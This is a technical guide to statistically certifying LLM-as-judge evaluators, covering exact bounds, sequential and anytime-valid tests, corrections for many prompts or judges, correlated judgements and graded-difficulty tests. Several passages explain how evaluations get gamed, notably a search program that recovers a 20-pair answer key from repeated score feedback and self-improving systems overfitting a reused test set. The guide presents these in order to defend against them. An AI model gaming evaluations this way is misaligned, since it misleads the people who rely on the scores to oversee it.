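*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to plan certificates for AI systems that act only when they are confident enough, such as an agent that either carries out an action or asks a person. Each certificate states that the system's precision, the share of its accepted outputs that are correct, meets a target within one group, such as one type of tool. The probability of obtaining a certificate, which the paper calls availability, is the power of the test.

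Their identity has two steps. If e* is the largest number of errors for which

P(Bin(n, 1 − p0) ≤ e*) ≤ α

then an evaluator with accuracy p earns the certificate with probability

P(Bin(n, 1 − p) ≤ e*)

Here Bin(n, q) is the number of errors in n independent judgements when each is wrong with probability q, and α is the permitted error rate. The identity is exact, and in 432 simulated cases the predicted and observed probabilities differed by 0.0007 on average.

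Certifying many groups requires a stricter test for each one. Priye and colleagues keep the probability of any false certificate, the familywise level, at 0.05 and divide it equally among the groups, so with fifty groups each test has an error rate of 0.001. Some of their other experiments use a familywise level of 0.10. For a target precision of 0.90 and a true error rate of 0.05, an 80% chance of certifying each group requires:

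| Groups | Examples per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 |
| 50 | 450 |
| 500 | 600 |

Fifty groups therefore need 22,500 examples in total. With that many, a tester should expect to certify only about forty of the groups, since each has an 80% chance of being certified. If the true error rate is 0.09 instead of 0.05, each group needs 13,407 examples, because the precision is then only one percentage point above the target. A small margin raises the number of examples needed per group much more than a large number of groups does.

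The threshold has a similar effect on a system that already exists. One of their examples is a language model that chose the right software tool call 83% of the time. With a target of 0.70 and a single group, they could certify the system to act on all of its calls. With a target of 0.80, they could certify 79% of the calls on average, and with a target of 0.90 only 17%.

The size of each group matters as well as the total. Suppose a tester draws 58 pairs at random from a pool in which half the pairs are code, and wants a certificate for code at a threshold of 0.90. The certificate requires at least 29 code pairs with no errors. Samples contain 29 code pairs on average, but many contain fewer, so even an evaluator that never errs would be certified in only 55% of tests. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of pairs of each kind in advance.

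Merging groups makes certificates easier to obtain, but an evaluator could be certified for essays and code combined despite poor accuracy on one of them. Choosing which groups to merge is also unreliable without good estimates of the error rates. In simulations with the true rates, the best choice increased the share of outputs covered by certificates by 16 percentage points on average compared with making the groups similar in size. The gain was only 0.5 points when the rates were estimated from a small sample.

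### Planning a test

A tester can plan a certificate in the following order. In the example, researchers are comparing two chatbots and can use at most four times as many prompts as they would need with a perfect evaluator.

1. Derive the threshold from the use. Here the budget gives 0.75. If a crude rule such as choosing the longer output does better than that on the test pairs, rebalance them or raise the threshold.

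2. Decide which kinds of pair need their own certificate. Here the tester wants an accuracy above 0.75 both on pairs where the first chatbot's answer is better and on pairs where the second's is better. If the certificate requires both, each test can use the full 5% error rate, because an evaluator that is too weak on either kind would still pass at most 5% of the time. Separate certificates for each kind would need a correction.

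3. Choose a cautious value for the true accuracy. A pilot on separate pairs can help, but an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.8 gets at least 18 out of 20 right in 21% of pilots, so a score of 90% is weak evidence for an accuracy of 0.9. In this example, earlier and larger tests support 0.9.

4. Find the number of pairs. For each candidate n, take the largest e for which BINOM.DIST(e, n, 1 − p0, TRUE) is at most 0.05 in a spreadsheet. The power is then BINOM.DIST(e, n, 1 − p, TRUE). With 45 pairs of each kind, the evaluator has an 84% chance of passing each test but only a 71% chance of passing both. With 55 of each kind and eight errors allowed, the chances are 91% and 82%, so the tester needs 110 pairs.

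5. If there aren't enough pairs, change the plan before the test begins. The tester can accept a lower threshold and pay for more comparisons later, certify fewer kinds of pair, or accept a lower chance of success. The tester should also work out whether even a perfect score would be enough, which at a threshold of 0.75 takes 11 pairs of each kind.

6. After the test, use the two measured accuracies to correct the chatbots' win rates, and include the uncertainty in those accuracies in the margin of error.

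## Repeated looks, many evaluators and related judgements

A tester can calculate the exact bound correctly and still certify far more than 5% of poor evaluators. This happens when the tester keeps checking the score and stops when it is favourable, tries many evaluators and reports the best, or counts closely related judgements as separate evidence.

### Stopping when the score looks good

Suppose an evaluator misses one of five pairs, so it fails a test that required all five. The tester adds three pairs and accepts seven correct out of eight, which would also pass a test planned with eight pairs. If the evaluator fails again, the tester adds another three and accepts nine out of 11.

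A guesser gets the first five pairs right 3.1% of the time. It can also pass at eight pairs by making one mistake in the first five and none in the next three. That adds 5 of the 256 possible sequences and raises the chance of passing to 5.1%. Extending the test to 11 pairs raises it to 6.3%. If the tester keeps extending the test in the same way, up to 18 pairs with five errors allowed, 9.9% of guessers pass. With no limit on the number of pairs, every guesser would eventually pass.

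Restarting the count after each mistake is worse. A guesser gets five in a row somewhere in 20 judgements 25% of the time.

An unexplained test length is the usual sign of this problem, especially if the test ended just after the bound passed the threshold. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns of the same error when developers test whether an update has improved a model. It calls a test anytime valid if the error rate stays within its limit no matter when the tester stops.

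If the tester wants only a few looks, the simplest remedy is to plan them and divide the 5% among them. For example, the evaluator could pass by getting the first six pairs right or by making at most four mistakes in 18. A guesser meets the first condition 1.6% of the time and the second 1.5% of the time, so it passes at most 3.1% of the time.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test for factory quality control that checks the evidence after every observation. It compares two possible accuracies, such as the threshold of 0.5 and a hoped-for 0.8. The tester tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the accuracy is 0.8, divided by their probability if it is 0.5.

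1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a correct judgement, multiply it by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.
3. After a wrong judgement, multiply it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.
4. Certify the evaluator if the ratio reaches 20, and stop without a certificate if it falls to 0.21. Otherwise, give the evaluator another pair.

The upper limit is 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate of 0.05. The lower limit is β/(1 − α), where β is the chance of failing an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.8. Here the tester accepts a β of 0.2.

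If the evaluator's first seven judgements are correct, the ratio rises to 26.8 and the evaluator is certified. With one mistake, it needs nine correct judgements out of ten. If its first two judgements are wrong, the ratio falls to 0.16 and the test ends.

A guesser passes this test about 3% of the time and judges about eight pairs on average. An evaluator with 0.8 accuracy passes about 86% of the time after an average of 13 or 14 pairs. A fixed test needs 18 pairs for similar power. The reduction in pairs is largest for poor evaluators, which tend to fail early.

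The test suits evaluators whose accuracy is close to the hoped-for value. If the true accuracy is 0.6, the ratio tends to fall, because each mistake lowers it by more than a correct judgement raises it. The evaluator will usually fail the test even though it is better than chance.

### Betting against the guesser

Wald's ratio is also the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets 60% of their current wealth, at even odds, that each judgement will be correct. A correct judgement multiplies this wealth by 1.6 and a mistake multiplies it by 0.4. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that a test built from such ratios is the same as Wald's test without a lower limit. Statisticians call the wealth an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

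If the evaluator is guessing, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at one dollar. If more than 5% of such gamblers ever reached 20 dollars and then stopped, the average would exceed one dollar. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Jean Ville proved this result, called Ville's inequality, in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes how statisticians use it to build tests and confidence bounds that remain valid at any stopping time.

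The wealth is also informative when the test ends early. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) gives the example of a gambler who stops at 16 dollars. Rejecting at the 5% level requires 20, but 16 is still reasonable evidence against the hypothesis.

Staking 60% works best if the accuracy is 0.8, which the tester doesn't know. To avoid choosing one value, the tester can spread the first dollar evenly over gamblers who assume accuracies from 0.5 to 1, and add up their winnings. After k correct judgements in a row, a gambler who assumes accuracy p has multiplied their money by (p/0.5)ᵏ, or (2p)ᵏ. Averaging over the range gives

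E = ∫ 2(2p)ᵏ dp, from p = 0.5 to 1, = (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

This is 10.5 after five correct judgements, 18.1 after six and 31.9 after seven. The evaluator therefore qualifies for a certificate after seven correct judgements in a row, two more than in a fixed test, but the tester may stop at any time or continue after a mistake.

For x correct judgements out of n, the wealth is

E = [C(n + 1, 0) + C(n + 1, 1) + … + C(n + 1, x)] / [(n + 1) × C(n, x)]

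The next table shows when it first reaches 20:

| Errors so far | Pairs needed | More than in a fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 23 | 5 |

The tester doesn't have to choose a row in advance, because the 5% error limit covers all the rows together. A guesser passes within the first 23 pairs only about 2% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) studies the unused part of this error allowance and shows how to calculate limits below 20 that keep the error rate within 5%. For a short test of one evaluator, the limit of 20 is easier to explain and requires only a few more pairs.

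Running the betting test against every possible threshold gives a lower confidence bound that stays valid no matter how often the results are checked. After the evaluator ranks ten out of ten pairs correctly, this bound is 0.65, compared with 0.74 for a test whose sample size was fixed at ten pairs in advance.

Anytime-valid tests are also useful after certification, because the provider of a judge model may change it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes continually re-testing the judge on fixed anchor items with known labels. These items stay the same when the system being evaluated changes, so a clear shift in the judge's results on them suggests that the judge has changed. The method limits the probability of ever wrongly attributing a change to the judge, and has a separate error allowance for false alarms about the system.

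### Rankings that people can check at any time

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses betting tests to rank models that answer the same benchmark questions. Several evaluators that judge the same test pairs and score 1 or 0 on each produce data of the same form, so the method could also rank evaluators by accuracy.

For every two models, some imaginary gamblers bet that the first will outscore the second on the next question, and others bet the opposite. Each stakes a fixed share of their wealth, from 3% to 50%. The method also keeps a list of all possible orderings of the models, including ties. If an ordering is true, the bets against it should not make money, so the method removes an ordering once the average wealth from those bets reaches 20. With 95% probability, it never removes the true ordering. It reports only what holds in all the remaining orderings.

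Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods falsely detected a difference at some point in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. The betting method did so in 1.6%. With a single planned check, the standard methods produced errors in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the additional errors.

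They also applied the method to 395 models from a public leaderboard, using results from 2024. It needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to settle whether each model was in the top three on the MMLU exam questions, because it could stop testing most models early. It saved less when models had similar scores. Among the 20 best models, halfway through the evaluation, it had certified half of the true differences on MMLU and almost none on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

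The set of models must be fixed in advance, and the questions must come in random order. The method also loses some power if the tester needs only one early look. A tester who can commit to a single look at a fixed number of pairs should use the exact bound.

### Testing many evaluators

If 20 evaluators all guess, the probability that at least one gets five out of five is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. Each test has an error rate of only 3.1%, but that rate doesn't apply when a tester runs 20 tests and reports only the winner. Readers should therefore be suspicious of a report that presents one evaluator and omits how many others took the test.

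As with certificates for several kinds of pair, the tester can divide the permitted error rate equally among the evaluators, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 evaluators, each test is allowed an error rate of 0.25%, so an evaluator that makes no mistakes must judge at least nine pairs to be certified. The probability of certifying one or more guessers is then at most 5%, even if the evaluators judge the same pairs and tend to make the same mistakes.

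The correction requires fewer extra pairs than one might expect. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.8 needs 33 pairs instead of 18 for about an 80% chance of passing. Alternatively, the tester can choose the best evaluator by any method and then test it alone on new pairs at the full 5% level.

A correction isn't necessary if, for example, 20 teams each test their own evaluator and publish every result, because the usual 5% limit applies to each certificate separately. Readers should still expect some false certificates if many of the evaluators are poor.

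### Trying many prompts on the same pairs

Testing 20 prompts on one judge creates the same problem as testing 20 judges. If all 20 guess independently on 16 pairs, there is a 54% chance that the best will get at least 12 (75%) right.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how little a developer can learn from such small sets. It studied programs that search for better prompts, including MIPROv2. In one group of runs, six to nine candidate prompts tied for the best score on 16 items, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

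Minor changes of wording give the search many chances to find a prompt that scores well by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching between two prompts with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. That test used only ten questions and two older OpenAI models, so the figure may differ for current judges.

A developer who sees results between attempts can cause more damage. Suppose a search program receives its total score on 20 pairs after each attempt. It can change its verdict on one pair at a time, check whether the score rises, and work out the whole answer key within 21 attempts. A Bonferroni correction for 21 prompts would not help, because the last prompt could contain the answers.

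### Safely reusing a test set

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, a model proposes several modifications, and the system uses a fixed evaluation set to decide whether to promote one. A modification may win because it was the luckiest in its round, because a lucky win becomes more likely over many rounds, or because earlier results helped the model adapt its proposals to the evaluation set.

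Their method, REUSE, shows the model only which modification was promoted, if any, and not the scores. New proposals can then depend on the evaluation set only through the record of past decisions. For any possible record, the next proposals would be the same whatever the evaluation set contained, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE divides the error allowance among all the records that could have occurred.

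With K proposals per round, the allowance for each proposal in round t, after p promotions, is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the p earlier promotions happened, and Kᵖ is the number of ways to choose the proposals that won them. The remaining factor of K covers the choice in the current round, and the terms in t and p keep the total within α.

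The number of wins a proposal needs rises quickly. Suppose K is 8, α is 0.05 and half of each allowance goes to testing whether the proposal is better. A proposal that never loses to the current system then needs to win on 11 tasks in the first round, and on 30 in the tenth round if there have been two promotions.

A developer looking for one certifiable judge can use a simpler correction. Suppose the developer tries up to ten prompts, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. Every new prompt then follows only failures, so there is only one possible record before each attempt. Dividing the 5% error allowance by ten is therefore enough, and a judge that ranks every pair correctly needs at least eight pairs to pass. If the developer also sees the scores, the two earlier results on a 20-pair test can form 441 possible records (21 × 21) by the third attempt, and dividing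 by ten is no longer enough.

Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that predicts the type of forest cover from geographical data. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals, and each method had 30 runs at each evaluation-set size. The table shows results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True improvement, percentage points |
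|---|---|---|---|
| Highest observed gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Separate 5% test for each proposal | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni over all proposals | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

A promotion counted as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The worst rule in the study made 89 false promotions, or 20.7% of all its promotions.

REUSE avoided false promotions, but the program improved just as much under the rule that accepted many of them. The Bonferroni rule, which ignores adaptation, also made no false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that adapting to the evaluation set caused additional errors. The case for correcting for adaptation is mainly mathematical.

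These evaluation sets were also much larger than most sets of test pairs. With only 20 or 50 pairs, choosing the prompt on separate pairs is still safer.

### Repeated judgements and shared prompts

Asking a judge about the same pair 50 times shows how steady its verdict is, but provides little new evidence about its accuracy on other pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. One judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the pairs, and the other did so on 10.

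The study found that a majority of 11 verdicts usually matched the majority of all 50. A majority of 11 is therefore a good estimate of the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict may be wrong.

Different pairs can also be related. If four pairs all concern the same coding problem and the judge misunderstands it, the judge may get all four wrong. Having many more judgements than original prompts is the warning sign. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges, has 250 relevance items drawn from 50 topics and 130 preference items drawn from 68 questions. Allowing for the shared sources didn't change its conclusions. It also reports that a script had ignored the recorded sources for two of its four tasks, so those results were wrongly labelled as allowing for them. Testers should therefore record the source of every pair and check that their software uses it.

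Having more judges score the same items has a similar limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine judges from seven model families were so strongly correlated that the panel gave about as much information as two independent judges. The panel also did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

### Ranking a whole list

Ranking five outputs from best to worst implies an order for ten pairs. There are 120 ways to rank five outputs, so a random ranking gets all ten pairs right 1 time in 120. A tester who treats the pairs as independent guesses might wrongly calculate this probability as 1 in 1,024.

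The pairs are related because an evaluator that places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. The difference matters more when the ranking contains mistakes. Four of the 120 possible rankings differ from the correct one only by a swap of two neighbours. Including the correct ranking itself, a random ranking gets at least nine of the ten pairs right in 5 of 120 cases, or 4.2%, compared with 1.1% if the pairs were independent. It gets at least eight right 11.7% of the time, compared with 5.5% for independent pairs.

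A perfect ranking of five outputs is therefore good evidence that the evaluator did not order that list at random. But it covers only one prompt, so it does not show how the evaluator would do on others. To certify the evaluator more widely, the tester can take one random pair from each of many lists and use the exact bound.

### The effective number of judgements

Sometimes a tester can't discard all but one pair from each prompt. The design effect gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence the full set contains:

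design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs in each group and ρ is the intra-group correlation. When ρ is 0, judgements in the same group are no more alike than judgements from different groups. When ρ is 1, the evaluator gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The effective sample size is the total number of pairs divided by the design effect.

For 60 pairs in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 3, so the 60 pairs are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. If the evaluator got 42 right, it would easily be certified as better than one half if the pairs were treated as independent, since guessing would score at least that high about 0.1% of the time. The same accuracy on 20 pairs would be 14 correct, which isn't enough to certify it.

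Adding pairs to one group helps less and less, because the group's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judgements about one prompt count as fewer than two independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for human preference judgements.

Small correlations also matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with 14 subjects. For the fourth and fifth models, the correlation within subjects was at most 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to separate the two models from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

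The design effect describes how much an average varies, and Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the exact formula is only a rough approximation. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets accuracy vary between groups. The correlation is also hard to estimate from only a few groups. The design effect is therefore more useful for planning a test than for issuing a certificate.

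### Resampling the groups

The cluster bootstrap estimates a bound directly from the variation between prompts. It resamples whole prompts, keeping all the judgements about each prompt together.

1. From a test with G prompts, draw G prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every judgement about each drawn prompt, and calculate the accuracy.
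3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 5th percentile of the accuracies as the lower bound.

Suppose an evaluator judges five pairs for each of 12 prompts, and gets all five right for nine prompts and all five wrong for the other three. Its observed accuracy is 75%. Treating the 60 judgements as independent gives a lower bound of 0.64. The cluster bootstrap gives 0.50, so the bound no longer exceeds one half. Counting each prompt as a single trial, with nine successes in 12, gives an exact bound of 0.47.

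The bootstrap bound is too high here because the method can only reuse the 12 prompts in the test. With a perfect score, every resample is also perfect, so the bound is 100% even with only two prompts. The tester should not use the bootstrap for perfect scores or for tests with few prompts.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cluster bootstrap to decide which records of AI agents' work a judge can assess without human help. Many agents attempt the same tasks, so their results are closely related. One collection had 520 records from 13 tasks, with an effective sample size of 30.

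In the TaskBoot method, the tester sets 40 cut-offs for the judge's score in advance. For each cut-off, the tester resamples the tasks and calculates the judge's error rate on the records it would decide. A cut-off is acceptable if the error rate exceeds the target in at most 0.125% of resamples (5% divided by 40). The tester then uses the acceptable cut-off that leaves the least work for people.

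Gan and colleagues compared this with a certificate that treats every record as independent. They used 512 records from 32 web tasks, with an intra-task correlation of 0.80. At a target error rate of 20%, the certificate that assumes independence allowed the judge to decide 98% of the records. When they resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of resamples, although the certificate was meant to keep that share to at most 5%.

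That comparison favours TaskBoot, because TaskBoot uses the same kind of resampling to choose its cut-offs. In simulations with known error rates, TaskBoot broke its guarantee in at most 1% of trials, even with 20 tasks. But Gan and colleagues also found no simulation in which the ordinary certificate broke its guarantee. They describe TaskBoot as an approximation that gets more accurate with more tasks, and do not claim a proof for small samples.

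The strictly valid methods tested, such as using one record per task, certified nothing on any of the seven collections, partly because the goal was so demanding. To certify an error rate below 10% at one of 40 cut-offs, a judge needs at least 64 independent records, even if it makes no mistakes. Certifying that an evaluator is right more than half the time takes only five prompts if it makes no errors, so using one pair per prompt is much more practical there.

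### When the judges are the sample

If a certificate is meant to cover judges in general, resampling the prompts isn't enough. In *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) analysed verdicts from 17 judge models on nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They called a comparison contested if at most 60% of the judges agreed. By this definition, 12.25% of comparisons were contested, with an exact 90% upper bound of 12.4%.

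Lu and colleagues then repeatedly drew two panels of eight judges and checked whether the upper bound from one panel covered the contested share in the other. The bound should have covered it in 90% of replicates but did so in only 55%. They attribute the shortfall to dependence between panels that scored the same comparisons.

The bound fails this often because it doesn't account for variation among judges. With so many comparisons, it lies only about 0.2 percentage points above the observed share. When Lu and colleagues resampled the 17 judges, the contested share ranged from 6.2% to 22.9%. The margin is tiny compared with that variation, so the second group's share exceeds the first group's bound almost half the time. Adding comparisons would shrink the margin further without making the eight judges more representative.

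Resampling the judges raised the 90% upper bound from 12.4% to 14.3%. A certificate for one named judge doesn't need this adjustment, because it covers only that judge. A tester who wants to certify that judges of a certain kind can rank outputs should sample several of them and resample both the judges and the prompts.

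## Finding the smallest difference an evaluator can rank

A certificate covers an evaluator's average accuracy over a set of pairs, and that average depends on how hard the tester made the pairs. Suppose an evaluator always prefers a good answer to a broken one but guesses between two good answers. It will score about 90% if 80% of the pairs contain a broken answer, but about 60% if only 20% do. A developer can't tell from either score whether the evaluator can choose between two competent drafts.

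An average can also hide a weakness on one kind of pair. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen3.5 judge on 485 pairs from RewardBench 2. The judge met their overall requirement for choosing the better answer, but under one of their two prompts it did so in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions.

An evaluator's resolution is the smallest difference in quality that it ranks correctly at a rate above the threshold. To measure it, the tester groups pairs of outputs by the size of the difference and certifies each group separately.

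### Testing from the largest difference down

1. Choose one kind of difference and a way to measure it that doesn't involve the evaluator, such as the number of wrong figures in a report.
2. Build a group of pairs for each of several sizes of difference, and plan the number of pairs in each group as for any other certificate.
3. Before the evaluator judges anything, fix the order of the groups, from the largest difference to the smallest, and the score that each requires.
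4. Test the evaluator on the group with the largest difference, using the full 5% error rate. If it passes, move to the next group, again using the full 5%.
5. Stop at the first failure. The certified resolution is the difference in the last group that the evaluator passed.

For example, a tester takes 30 financial reports and makes four versions of each, with one, two, five and nine wrong figures. Each version keeps all the errors of the version before it, so the right order is known. The tester pairs the one-error version with each of the others, which gives differences of one, four and eight errors. Because both outputs in a pair contain errors, the evaluator can't succeed just by noticing whether a report has any.

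With 30 pairs in a group and a threshold of one half, the evaluator needs 20 correct, which a guesser achieves 4.9% of the time. Suppose the results are:

| Extra errors in the worse version | Correct out of 30 | How often a guesser does this well | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | Less than 0.001% | 0.905 | Pass |
| 4 | 24 | 0.07% | 0.643 | Pass |
| 1 | 17 | 29% | 0.402 | Fail |

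The certified resolution is four errors. The evaluator may also be able to rank differences of two or three errors, which the test didn't include. It may be better than chance at a difference of one, since an evaluator with 60% accuracy would fail a 30-pair group 71% of the time.

A single test of all 90 pairs would have hidden this pattern. The evaluator ranked 71 of them correctly, which gives a lower bound just above 0.70, so it would have passed certification at a threshold of 0.70 without good evidence that it can rank the smallest differences.

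### Why this order needs no further correction

If the tester ran the three tests separately at the 5% level, a guesser would pass at least one of them 14% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the three groups would fix this, but an evaluator would then need 22 correct answers in each group instead of 20. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.7 gets at least 20 right in 73% of tests, but at least 22 in only 43%.

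Testing groups in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the total error rate at 5% without dividing it among the groups. Consider the first group in which an evaluator's true accuracy is at or below the threshold. Any certificates for earlier groups are correct. The evaluator passes this group's test at most 5% of the time, and it must pass to reach the later groups. The chance of any false certificate is therefore at most 5%, however many groups follow.

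This argument doesn't assume that accuracy falls steadily as the differences shrink. The groups also don't need to be independent, so the tester can use the same 30 reports in every group, but each pair within a group should come from a different report.

The disadvantage is that one failure ends the test. An evaluator that scored 19, 30 and 30 would earn no certificate, although it would have passed the second and third groups if the tester had divided the 5% among all three. Starting with the largest difference makes an early failure less likely, because most evaluators should find those pairs easiest. A score of 19 followed by two perfect scores would suggest that something is wrong with the pairs in the first group.

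The tester can't rearrange or merge groups after seeing the scores. In the example, merging the pairs that differ by four errors with those that differ by one would give 41 correct out of 60, which a guesser achieves only 0.3% of the time. The tester could then claim a resolution of one error, although almost all the evidence comes from the four-error pairs.

The 5% also applies only to the claim that accuracy exceeds one half in every certified group. The bounds of 0.905 and 0.643 each have their own 5% error rate, so the chance that at least one of them is too high may be as much as 10%.

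### How to measure the difference

Counting planted errors works when the tester can create outputs with a chosen number of errors. For computer programs, the tester can use the share of hidden tests that each program passes. Equal steps in the count may differ in importance, since one wrong figure may be trivial and another may reverse the report's conclusion. A count also covers only one kind of difference. An evaluator that can detect four extra wrong figures may not notice a missing argument, so testing for missing arguments requires a separate series of groups.

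People usually have to judge the size of differences in style or clarity. Brocai and Becker measured the difference between two texts by their distance in a human ranking. They recommend that benchmark designers rank outputs where possible, because isolated pairs don't show how far apart the outputs are. They also consider asking annotators how close each pair is, or treating their disagreement as a sign of closeness, but they know of no systematic study of how well disagreement tracks distance.

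The evaluator's own scores are a poor measure of how much two outputs differ in quality. If an evaluator responds only to length, the group with the "largest differences" will contain the pairs that differ most in length, whatever their quality.

A judge may rank outputs much as a person does but exaggerate the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge model with a human rater on 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a finished program, and a version refined by a language model. Both the judge and the rater preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs, but the gap between the judge's scores was 2.8 times the gap between the rater's. With only one rater, the study can't show which gap was more accurate.

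A judge's confidence has the same problem. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages that people had graded for relevance to a search query. On one dataset, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong, so grouping these pairs by confidence would hardly separate those it can rank from those it can't. When the models missed a difference, they tended to call a tie rather than choose the worse passage.

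### Fitting a curve instead

Psychologists who study perception often fit a psychometric curve, which gives the probability of a correct judgement for every size of difference. A simple version is

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

Here d is the difference and s describes how quickly accuracy improves as d grows. When d is zero, accuracy is one half. The curve has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, which Brocai and Becker use to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. In that model, each text has a hidden strength, and d/s is the difference between the two texts' strengths.

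Fitting this curve to the 90 judgements in the example gives an s of about 2.3, so the evaluator would reach 75% accuracy at a difference of s × ln 3, or about 2.5 errors. This figure is more precise than the certified resolution of four errors because the curve uses all the judgements together and estimates accuracy at differences the tester didn't include.

But the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. At a difference of one error, the curve gives an accuracy of 61%, largely because the evaluator did well at differences of four and eight errors. The curve also gives an accuracy above one half for every difference larger than zero, but this follows from its formula and not from the test results, so it isn't evidence that the evaluator beats chance at very small differences.

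The formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% for large differences. Brocai and Becker found that every judge was sometimes inconsistent, even on the pairs furthest apart in the human ranking. They suggest that the models treated some of these texts as close when people did not. A more realistic curve would level off below 100%, and that upper limit would also have to be estimated.

More elaborate models have similar limits. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a judge's ratings to estimate a hidden quality score for each output, does the same with people's ratings, and compares how widely the two sets of scores are spread. A similar spread doesn't show that the judge put the outputs in the right order. A curve is useful for choosing which differences to test or describing results in more detail, but the certificate should rest on the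 separate groups.

### Evidence from agreement and stability

Several studies suggest that judges are less reliable on small differences, but many of them measure agreement between judges or the stability of their verdicts, not accuracy.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Across answers by the same model, the correlation between judges' scores averaged only 0.72.

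This fits the idea that judges can separate weak models from strong ones more easily than they can separate two similar answers. But the two figures are different kinds of correlation, and the first would tend to be higher anyway, because it averages out noise and covers models of very different quality. Song and colleagues also had no human ratings, so they could not measure the judges' accuracy.

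*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer pattern in the stability of judges' verdicts. It used three judge models to sort research questions for investors by difficulty. The judges compared the questions in pairs, decided which was harder, and gave a margin from 1 (close) to 3 (very clear). When the researchers swapped the order of the two questions in 20,000 pairs, the judges' combined verdict changed in 28% of cases with a margin of 1, 11% with a margin of 2, and 2% with a margin of 3.

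The margin here is the judges' own confidence, so the result shows only that they were less stable when they were less sure, not that they were right when they were sure. Brocai and Becker take their gaps from human rankings instead. On school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter, though these figures still measure only stability.

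### Evidence from pairs with a known order

In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), six judge models compared questions from two medical licensing exams, the USMLE and the PANCE, and chose the harder one. The researchers checked these choices against the questions' known difficulty. Accuracy generally rose with the gap in difficulty, and the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, exceeded 80% for the largest gaps.

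Agreement between a judge's verdicts in the two orders didn't rise with the gap in the same way. It seemed to depend more on the model, and Gemma 3 was very consistent despite being much less accurate than Gemma 4. A tester who grouped these pairs and measured only this agreement would have missed the effect of the gap. However, the judges were comparing the difficulty of questions, which may be harder or easier for them than comparing the quality of answers.

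The closest published example of a graded test comes from Usami and colleagues. They wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and made a series of answers to each task in which every answer met all the requirements of the one before and one more. The better answer in a pair therefore met between one and five additional requirements. Three judge models saw each pair in both orders, and a tie counted as a miss:

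| Judge | Right when the gap was one requirement | Right when the gap was five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% |

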